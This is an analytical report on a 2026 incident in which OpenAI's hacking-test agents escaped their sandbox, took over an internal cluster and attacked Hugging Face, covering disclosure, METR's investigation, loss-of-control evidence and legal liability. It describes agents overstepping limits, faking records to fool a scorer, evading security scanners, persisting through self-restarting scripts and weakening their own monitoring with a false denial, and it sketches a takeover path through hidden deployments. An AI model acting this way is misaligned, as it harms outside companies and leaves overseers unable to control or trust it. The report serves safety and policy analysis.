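Responders disabled the message board's repositories early on 20 July, so OpenAI already knew about the board when it published its first post the next day. It had known since 5 July that agents had taken over the package store, and it also knew that they had become administrators of a research cluster on 19 July. The post mentions none of this directly. It says only that the models gained more privileges and moved between systems in the "research testing environment".

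Two sentences in the post are hard to defend. One says that OpenAI's benchmarks run in a "highly isolated environment", although responders had found Artifactory compromised 16 days earlier. The other immediately follows the description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers: "OpenAI’s security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." The team had discovered the separate break-in at OpenAI. The next paragraph credits Hugging Face with stopping the attack on its own systems, but a reader would still think that OpenAI had caught it too.

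In its July update, OpenAI wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This was accurate, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already released and the other model was a prototype. But the update left out an attack on OpenAI's own systems nine days earlier by a model related to Astra, OpenAI's next model.

OpenAI also wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. This is consistent with the record if OpenAI meant only activity on other companies' services, which is the subject of the next bullet point, but hard to reconcile with the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster if it meant all activity.

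OpenAI may have waited for security reasons, though it hasn't said so. It was rebuilding the cluster and still looking for flaws, and a detailed account could have helped someone else get in. But it could still have said in one sentence that agents had also compromised its own systems.

OpenAI's response to Reuters adds to the doubts. The company alleged inaccuracies in the story about the delay without telling Reuters what they were, and its own report later confirmed the story's main point.

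OpenAI seems to have published the scale of the attack and the agents' motives roughly as it learned them. But for at least two weeks it held back what it knew about its own failures, and its first post made its containment and detection look better than they were. We can't tell whether anyone intended this. The warnings in May and June had not reached the leaders of the July response, and whoever wrote the post may not have known about them either.

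### What early reports got wrong

Reuters was still writing about one "rogue agent" on 28 July, an understandable mistake because neither company had yet said how many agents were involved. The mistake affected how people explained the attack, since a single agent would have needed to find every step itself, while hundreds could share discoveries.

Reports of the agents' motive reversed after METR published its report. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* had said the models hacked Hugging Face "to steal the answers". Forlini later wrote that the agents weren't after the exam's answers and called the attack an elaborate cover-up. METR's evidence is more mixed, since a sizeable minority of the agents it examined mainly sought solutions or other agents' records.

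In July, Forlini also misread OpenAI's statement about upcoming releases. She reported that none of the models that exploited Hugging Face were intended for the public, but one of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released that month.

OpenAI's own alert started the investigation. But Paganini went further than the Reuters story he was summarizing and wrote that OpenAI's staff were reading Hugging Face's blog to learn what their model had been doing.

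The length of the attack also caused confusion. Agents were inside Hugging Face for two and a half days, but the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) spread the direct attack over six days, which is about how long METR followed the message board. Calling it a "ten-week breach" of the company is also wrong, because ten weeks is the time between the first message-board post on 12 May and OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, and agents spent most of that time misusing OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has found no link between the agents' use of exposed Hugging Face tokens in May and the July break-in.

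### METR's proposal and the access it received

In late July, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to determine what the agents did and why, how training had produced the behavior, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and suggested narrower first investigations to establish basic facts sooner.

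OpenAI announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behavior. The assessment OpenAI allowed was much closer to narrow than to broad.

| What METR said investigators need | What it received from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, almost all from one week |
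| Interviews with staff | Conversations with staff, which OpenAI arranged |
| Searches of training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed questions; OpenAI did its own |
| Tests that remove parts of the training data to see their effect | Outside the agreed questions |
| A judgment on whether the planned fixes address the causes | Outside the agreed questions |

Greenblatt (2026) describes 7 to 13 July as the period that "OpenAI defined as in-scope", although METR's report formally covers the period from 26 June. OpenAI also commented on a draft of the report, and in response METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

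Despite these limits, the report was not flattering to OpenAI. Platformer based the headline of its column, *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, on the investigators' findings. The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but METR's figures support the headline. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice after what was meant to be a single visit.

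But the investigators' scope excluded the subjects on which OpenAI's candor is most in doubt: its handling of the alerts, the earlier incidents in training and the takeover of its cluster. CrowdStrike worked on the wider response, but OpenAI's report says the firm was retained to assist the company's outside lawyers, so its role differed from that of an investigator who publishes independently.

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and thanked OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts. That praise is fair with regard to access to the agents' reasoning. But the exercise has a serious weakness as a model for the investigations METR had proposed, because the company under investigation chose the dates and the questions and could decide whether to invite anyone next time.

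## What the incident says about loss of control

In its August summary, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably stop them. The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions in July, but whether OpenAI could reliably stop them is less clear. Its staff began stopping the test runs within hours of the 19 July alert, but by then agents had been online for 11.5 days, and an earlier repair had kept them off the internet for less than two days.

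Several things would have to go wrong before people permanently lost control of AI systems. The July incident provides strong evidence for some of them, and weak or no evidence for others.

| Part of the threat | What would count as evidence | In this incident |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against known instructions | An agent understands a limit and crosses it | Shown |
| Leaving containment | An agent reaches systems its operator meant to close off | Shown |
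| Gaining access and resources | An agent obtains credentials, privileges or computing power that nobody gave it | Shown for access, weakly for computing power |
| Coordinating | Separate agents work together without permission | Shown |
| Concealing | Agents hide what they do from the people overseeing them | Shown weakly |
| Surviving shutdown | Agents keep running, or regain access, after operators try to stop them | Shown weakly |
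| Copying model weights | Agents take the files needed to run a model elsewhere | Not shown |
| Holding aims beyond the task | Agents pursue goals that their assignment doesn't explain | Shown weakly |

### Known limits, containment and access

Some agents wrote that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face and then attacked it. OpenAI also published reasoning from agents that refused. One saw on the message board that other agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." Some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

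These refusals show that agents in the same test could recognize the limit and respect it. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports how many agents refused, but probably only a small minority did, because over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack.

The agents escaped through Artifactory more than once and collected administrator rights and production credentials from two companies. METR had an AI model search the transcripts for other organizations that agents had hacked on the way to Hugging Face. The investigators skimmed the results and saw no other major targets. Their assignment did not include attacks made for other reasons.

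The agents gained little computing power of their own. They ran commands on other people's machines, but the published accounts don't describe them running an AI model there. As far as we know, each agent still depended on OpenAI's hardware, in a run that OpenAI had started and set the budget for. The agent stopped when the run ended, even if it had found passwords, though scripts it had left behind could keep working.

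An agent that copied its own model's weights could escape this dependence, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. No published account describes agents taking weights. After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, removed other available copies and began replacing the encryption keys.

The agents' best opportunity to steal weights was probably on 19 July, when they read 956 stored credentials inside OpenAI. It is unclear whether any of these gave access to weights. METR did not examine that episode, so we depend on OpenAI's account of it.

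### Coordination and concealment

About 700 agents coordinated in the attack, but they often got in each other's way. One wrote on the board that another agent's hijacked Hugging Face workers were blocking a shared channel and that its operators had "ignored our pause requests". A group like this can do a lot of damage, but it would struggle with a plan that required every member to keep quiet.

Some of the agents' projects could continue after the agents working on them had stopped. METR found two agents that had agreed to monitor a modified target program in Artifactory's cache and restore it if it disappeared. The investigators think the agreement was meant to keep the program in place if either agent crashed.

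The evidence on concealment is more mixed. Agents faked small parts of their own records to fool the automatic scorer. Hiding from the people in charge would matter more for loss of control, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about doing so. OpenAI's researchers were also running monitors for severe deception, and told METR they had found nothing notable in the transcripts scanned so far.

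Agents often tried to get past automated security checks. When a scanner rejected one agent's files because they contained a stolen token, the agent planned to disguise the token. In one unusual case, an agent considered keeping a method off the message board because wider use might lead someone to fix the flaw.

The agents' best technique for faking records hid the command an agent was really running, and could in principle have misled people too. But the transcript still showed the steps to set it up and any output the agent read back, so a careful reader could have noticed. Platformer points out that future agents might succeed where these mostly failed, which could make an incident like this impossible to reconstruct. These agents already had much of the technical skill, but made little apparent effort to use it against human reviewers.

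### Shutdown and longer-term aims

The agents did little to keep themselves running. Some ended their own runs to help others. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another posted on the board that its stolen credential no longer worked.

The incident is weak evidence about how agents would respond to a real shutdown, because few of the agents involved seem to have known that anyone was trying to stop them. They did try to keep their access to Hugging Face's servers by setting up programs that restarted themselves, but Hugging Face still removed them.

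The agents' access was harder to remove inside OpenAI. A second group of agents regained administrator rights with the signing key that the first group had stolen, but the second group existed only because OpenAI had launched it. The agents' return after the repairs of 5 and 6 July also depended on OpenAI restarting its tests with the same model.

The agents' aims went beyond their assignments in one respect. According to OpenAI, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and other capabilities that might be useful to the group. METR paraphrases one agent as thinking that "generic capabilities could be useful for my peer community". This is worrying because an agent that gathers access without a specific task in mind can later use it for many purposes.

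Still, most of this activity served to help agents pass the test, and none of the published reasoning describes a goal that would have continued after the test ended. The investigation could not determine how far the agents would have gone, because that question was outside its agreed scope.

### What METR had predicted

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, two months before the attack, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal 'rogue deployment'", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR did not expect the agents to be able to make such a deployment robust enough to withstand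 a serious effort to remove it.

METR also reported in May that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. The ExploitGym agents on the message board did both, and most of them were stuck on unsolved tasks.

Whether the July agents formed a rogue deployment depends on how strictly we read the definition, though the distinction hardly mattered for Hugging Face. The agents used runs that OpenAI's staff had launched and knew about, rather than starting hidden runs of their own. But for 11.5 days, the staff did not know that the agents were using the runs for another purpose.

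METR's judgment about robustness also held up. The agents discussed their plans openly in text that OpenAI kept, and responders stopped the runs and removed the agents' accounts within about a day of taking the 19 July alert seriously. OpenAI has not reported that the agents kept any access after the cleanup.

But "minimal" is a poor description of 1,200 agents. By 19 July, agents also had some of what they would need for a more robust deployment. They controlled the cluster that supported OpenAI's research sandboxes and had credentials for its security sensors. Agents trying to stay hidden might have used those credentials to interfere with monitoring.

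METR's forecast also concerned earlier models. OpenAI began training the research model behind most of the attack in May or June, so METR could not have tested the finished version. The forecast was accurate, but the limits METR found in the spring may no longer apply.

### A security failure or a step toward takeover

Alan Woodward thought the agent had simply done what it was asked. He told Stokel-Walker that its methods were not wholly new, but that its ability to combine several vulnerabilities and keep going into a live system stood out. He thought allowing it to get that far was "probably slightly reckless", which puts the blame on the people running the test.

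Two other people interviewed for the same article also emphasized security. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, said the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the startup Abundant Security, said OpenAI should probably have "air gapped" its test environment, meaning disconnected it from all outside networks.

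The critics all spoke on or before 22 July, when little was known about OpenAI's setup. Details that emerged in August support their criticism. All the agents shared a store that could reach the internet, and on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue in June.

But poor security explains only how the agents got out. A gap in a sandbox is harmless unless something inside tries to use it, and these agents searched for gaps for weeks. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have been willing to attack it. Saxe also saw the incident as more than a security problem. He called the testing "totally normal" and said the models had become capable enough for a failed test to spill into real systems. He expected people to look back on the incident as "an inflection point in AI safety".

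Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, reached the most alarming conclusion. In a Substack essay quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 471* and by Platformer, she wrote that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage describes how far the incident had moved toward a takeover, not how likely a takeover is. Her starting point was the publicly known reward hacking of six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or opened answer files they weren't supposed to see.

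The takeover she imagined would begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden deployment and interfere with the monitoring meant to detect it. They would then bring newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to these models, the group could gain control of the company and of future AI development. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same AI systems.

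Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step, a hidden deployment, within about six months. She based this on the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their efforts to alter records. She also thought they could easily have been much more secretive if they had been trying to fool human investigators. She did not predict a takeover within those six months.

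Cotra had better access to the evidence than almost anyone outside OpenAI, and the incident supports her description of how far agents had come. It's harder to say how far they still are from a takeover, because there is no agreed scale for measuring progress toward one and the missing steps may be the hardest. Agents would have to hide from people for months, survive a deliberate attempt to remove them, and either copy model weights or keep control of a company's computers. The July evidence for each of these is weak or absent.

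Her argument is strongest if the agents didn't take those steps mainly because they weren't trying to. In that case, a change in agents' goals could matter more than further improvement in their abilities, and it might come with little warning. Researchers could test this by giving agents a reason to hide from human reviewers, in a properly isolated environment, and seeing how well they hide.

In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ajeya Cotra said the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". In July, investigators could read the agents' plans in the agents' own words. Agents that hide their tracks better would leave less evidence, and companies might not publish what they find.

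In the July incident, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for days and then regained it. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* makes a broader claim in its subtitle, "we are losing control of AI agents". The incident alone does not show whether companies in general are losing control, which depends on what has happened elsewhere.

### Whether July was an outlier

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of events, so its technical report calls the attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". METR did not test this description because its agreed questions did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

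Others expected more incidents. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Fortune (2026) in July, "We need to get ready, the entire industry, for this to happen more." Axios wrote in August that the breach raised questions about whether companies' test environments and safeguards could keep pace with their models. OpenAI's own forecast also fits poorly with the word "outlier". In the summary it published the same day, OpenAI predicted that many other companies' models, including open ones that anyone can run, would soon be about as capable.

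Cases that became public in the autumn further weaken OpenAI's description of the July breach as an outlier. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, before OpenAI gave that description, though it may not have found them all by then.

An OpenAI agent had already breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, before the Hugging Face breach, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

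In October, OpenAI described two later cases, covered in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases are relevant to concealment, for which the July evidence was weak, because weaker monitoring makes it harder for people to see what agents do. The false denial is also closer to deceiving a person than anything METR found aimed at OpenAI's staff.

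METR says other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. It cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behavior during cyber tests.

The size of the July attack may still be exceptional. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. But in other settings, agents had also broken rules, reached outside systems and found unapproved ways to communicate. The two monitoring cases reportedly began with routine instructions, so agents can act against OpenAI's intentions without being given an impossible hacking task.

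We can't estimate how often agents misbehave from these cases. OpenAI found many of them by searching for particular kinds of behavior and then decided what to publish. Serious cases are more likely to be noticed, and cases that nobody noticed are missing. OpenAI's count also leaves out the runs that went well. The cases may cluster in May and June because agents behaved worse in those months, or because OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly.

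The share of agents that joined the July attack depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. Among agents that had been on the message board for four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Most agents never found the board, so we don't know what they would have done there. Such an attack looks rare if agents found the board by luck, but much less rare if agents with more time or ability would usually find one.

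To estimate the rate of serious misbehavior, OpenAI or an outside investigator would need to choose runs at random, check them thoroughly and publish the result even if it was unremarkable. If they checked 3,000 runs and found no serious misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 20 agents in a test of 20,000 would misbehave.

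## Who is responsible for the harm

By early December 2026, a nonprofit group and the state of California had sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but no ruling on the company's liability had been reported. Computer crime laws mostly punish people who meant to break in, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. Negligence law fits the facts better, though it may not cover all of Hugging Face's losses.

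### Investigations, lawsuits and statements about fault

Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. There is no public sign of what the FBI did next, and coverage of the later lawsuits mentions no criminal charges.

In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. A coalition of states accuses the company of having "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The word "released" is wrong for the research model, which OpenAI used only internally. The error could matter in court, because consumer protection law mainly concerns what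 a company sells and what it tells the public.

Alabama announced its own investigation on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that the state subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether the company's safety controls had broken consumer protection law.

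California had more leverage. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year earlier under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. On 1 October, Bonta revealed that he had subpoenaed the company, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

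Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, brought the first lawsuit on 29 September. It wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, including through its agents (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST isn't asking for damages, and Hugging Face is not a party (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that Hugging Face was "the obvious potential plaintiff" and that there were "structural reasons" why it had not acted (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

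California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and wants it to change them and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those cases may have been minor, and the figure will help the state most if many of the cases happened before July.

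In the complaint, the state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. But in OpenAI's timeline, its own alert came first, and its staff then contacted Hugging Face.

OpenAI accepts that its models carried out the attack but does not accept that it broke the law. It called the LASST suit "completely without merit", and its spokesman told the Associated Press that California was singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. In the statements reported so far, Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, has not accused OpenAI of breaking the law. His request for $100 million worth of computing power is the closest he has come to asking for compensation. Reporters covering the lawsuits have not mentioned any settlement or payment.

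### Intent and the Morris worm

The central offense in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The agents' reported actions would probably fit that description if a person had performed them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. But prosecutors can't charge an AI agent, so they would have to show that OpenAI, or someone working there, had the necessary intent.

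Security expert Schneier asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI under this law. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, which he called "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords. Morris wanted to expose weak security and tried to make the program hard to notice, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites.

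At the time, the law punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he also intended the loss. In United States v. Morris (1991), a federal appeals court held that only the access had to be intentional and upheld his conviction.

That ruling would help a prosecutor answer the possible defense that OpenAI never wanted to harm Hugging Face. The court also upheld the conviction even though the worm had spread without further direction from Morris, as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point out in *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr.

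Morris released his worm on purpose, using a computer at MIT to hide where it came from, and he meant it to enter other people's machines. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to attack only their assigned targets and had controls, however inadequate, to keep them off the internet. Morris was convicted of intentional access, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove here.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a way around this. One part of the CFAA covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to outside networks could count as reckless. This may be true, but the access itself must still be intentional.

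They also cite Bowen v. Porsche, in which a court let a case proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update allegedly damaged a vehicle's system. The carmaker meant to send the update, so the case has the same limit as Morris.

The argument for charges would be stronger if managers had known that agents were inside other companies' computers and let them continue. Nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. In June, an executive order directed the US attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases involving AI, but the order can't remove the requirement of intent.

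In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, said he would expect an indictment or sanctions if a foreign state had intentionally done the same thing. His comparison changes the most important fact, which is intent. Schneier changed only the company's nationality, and thought the same accident at a Chinese company would have caused an international crisis. He may be right about the politics, but the CFAA's intent requirement would pose the same problem.

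The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 too, and asks whether it should be a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause serious cyber harm.

### California's law on knowing access

LASST relies on a California law under which liability is somewhat easier to establish. The law applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed, so OpenAI need not have done the hacking directly. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers acted with actual knowledge or willful blindness.

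Since January, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", so OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the agents acted alone. But LASST still has to prove knowledge, and OpenAI can still argue about causation and foreseeability.

Some of the agents knew they lacked permission, in the sense that they wrote it in their reasoning. LASST quotes this reasoning, but courts have not settled whether an agent's "knowledge" counts as the knowledge of the company that runs it. LASST could instead combine what different employees knew, an approach some US courts have accepted for corporations. But none of the employees who saw the warnings in May and June is known to have been aware of a break-in at Hugging Face.

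LASST also has to show that the incident harmed LASST itself. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others instead of doing their usual work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes this part of the case more plausible.

### Negligence and the warnings before July

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law covers. The plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant intended to break in. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues that negligence may suit the case better than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because OpenAI chose to turn off safeguards in an environment that failed to contain the models.

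Duty is easier to establish than breach. California law generally requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to injure others, and an outside company that had no say in the test is an obvious candidate for that protection. Whether OpenAI breached its duty depends largely on what it could have foreseen.

*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues that the attack was predictable because agents in the original ExploitGym experiments had already used flaws they weren't assigned. This is weak evidence, since those agents stayed within their assigned targets. A closer precedent came in April, when, according to KQED, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to do so.

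OpenAI's own experience is much better evidence. Two days after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory, OpenAI restarted its tests with the same model. By then, a reasonable company should have expected the agents to try again.

Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not every technical step. OpenAI could argue in its defense that it had replaced the server, repaired the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. The agents then used flaws that nobody knew existed, but OpenAI could know they were looking for flaws without predicting which one they would find next.

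In 1947, the US judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. OpenAI could have delayed the test or cut Artifactory off from the internet. Nobody has published figures for the cost of either precaution, but *P* was much higher after 5 July than OpenAI could have assumed in April.

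In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organizations' systems during tests after a configuration error left them online, according to Cohen and colleagues. This supports OpenAI's claim that the problem isn't unique to it, but doesn't show that OpenAI was careful, because US courts can find a common practice negligent.

It looks fairly clear that the decision to restart caused the harm, because without the July test there would have been no agents to attack Hugging Face. It is less clear whether the 27 June decision to let an earlier run continue caused it, because OpenAI might have run the same test in July anyway.

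### Losses and strict liability

Hugging Face has not published what its response to the attack cost. Under the CFAA, a victim can sue for the cost of responding to a break-in if losses reach $5,000 within a year. California's computer crime law also lets the owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder changed anything. Both claims require a violation, so the victim would still have to prove intent or knowledge.

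A negligence claim avoids that problem but may not cover the same costs. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a large gas leak could not recover financial losses in negligence when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face would have to argue that its altered and compromised servers count as damaged property, or that its relationship with OpenAI justifies an exception.

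Strict liability would make OpenAI pay even if it had taken reasonable care. US courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, limits it to uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful.

Only a few companies test the hacking skills of the most advanced models, and that rarity favors strict liability. But the July attack caused no known physical harm, which weighs against it. Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack, which points to negligence instead. OpenAI could answer a negligence claim by arguing that no reasonable precaution could have contained its agents, but that argument would strengthen the case for strict liability.

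There is also an economic reason to make the tester pay. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by Mondaq, described the cost a lab's test imposes on outsiders as "a classic externality", meaning a cost that the party causing it does not bear. If OpenAI gains from testing while Hugging Face pays when a test goes wrong, OpenAI has less reason to spend money on isolation.

### Other people's weaknesses

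*OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) describes a "four-company liability gap". The agents exploited weaknesses at several organizations, but those organizations are not all equally responsible.

| Party | Weakness the agents used | Likely effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Flaws in its dataset software and an administrator credential shared between clusters | Could reduce what it recovers, and its own customers might have claims against it |
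| The Modal customer | A public application that ran strangers' code without a login | Weakens its own claim to have been hacked; might owe something to Hugging Face |
| JFrog | Unknown flaws in Artifactory | Little on the record shows carelessness |
| Users who exposed tokens | Working keys left in public | Careless with their own accounts, but remote from the later damage |

Under California's rules on shared fault, a careless victim recovers less but doesn't lose the whole claim. If a court put Hugging Face's loss at $1 million and its share of the fault at 20%, Hugging Face could still recover $800,000. For financial losses, it could generally collect the full $800,000 from OpenAI, which would then have to pursue anyone else at fault for their shares.

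The shared administrator credential is the best argument for reducing the damages Hugging Face can recover, since it was a mistake and let the agents spread much further. The dataset flaws are a weaker argument because most large services have some undiscovered flaws, and few victims could recover anything if those excused intruders.

The Modal customer had invited the public to run code in its application, so it is harder to say that the agents' first use of it was unauthorized. But permission to run code in one container doesn't extend to using that container to attack another company.

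JFrog sold a product for storing software packages, and OpenAI chose to rely on it to block internet access for agents trained in hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) also does not allow civil claims for negligent software design. OpenAI might have a contract claim against JFrog, but the contract terms are not public.

Leaving a token exposed makes theft easier but doesn't give anyone permission to use it. The users also had no reason to expect hundreds of agents to use their tokens to get into Hugging Face's own systems.

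OpenAI bears the most moral and legal responsibility. It chose the models, removed safeguards, set the agents to work and was the only party that could have stopped all of them at once. It also had the clearest warning, while Hugging Face and the others didn't know the test was taking place.

Blame is harder to assign within OpenAI. The on-call staff who let a test continue on 27 June made a poor decision, but probably with limited information and authority. Those who restarted the tests had more power to prevent the attack. So did the executives who had reportedly received a warning about monitoring months earlier. OpenAI hasn't named the people who approved the restart or said what they knew.

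Blaming the agents would not help anyone recover their losses, because an agent has no money to pay damages and US law does not treat it as a person who can be held liable.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

California's SB 53, which took effect in January, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines these models by the computing power used to train them, so an unreleased model can be covered.

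| Type of incident under SB 53 | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury | No known theft or injury |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Nothing reported comes close |
| "Loss of control" of a model "causing death or bodily injury" | Control lost, but no known injury |
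| A model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

KQED overstates the law's limits when it reports that the law covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophe and expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The fourth type of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, requires no injury. Its exclusion applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

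OpenAI could still argue that the fourth type doesn't apply. The agents forged access tokens and faked small parts of their records, but they were mostly trying to pass a test, and METR found little effort to mislead OpenAI's staff. Whether their conduct showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgment. If it did, and the 15 days ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to report. The law keeps such reports confidential, so the public may not know whether OpenAI filed one.

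Hugging Face and the public would not have learned of the breach even from a report to the state. California requires hacked companies to disclose certain data breaches, so it places a clearer duty on victims than on a company whose AI did the hacking.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and "serious harm to property or the environment". Hugging Face's compromised servers might count as property, but no published figure shows how serious the harm was.

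The act also excludes research and testing of models "prior to their being placed on the market", which probably exempts the internal research model. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception seems meant for planned trials rather than a test that accidentally reached outside systems.

The exclusion fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI had already released it. A regulator could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that took part in the same attack. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED doesn't name them.

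## How to secure AI tests and the services around them

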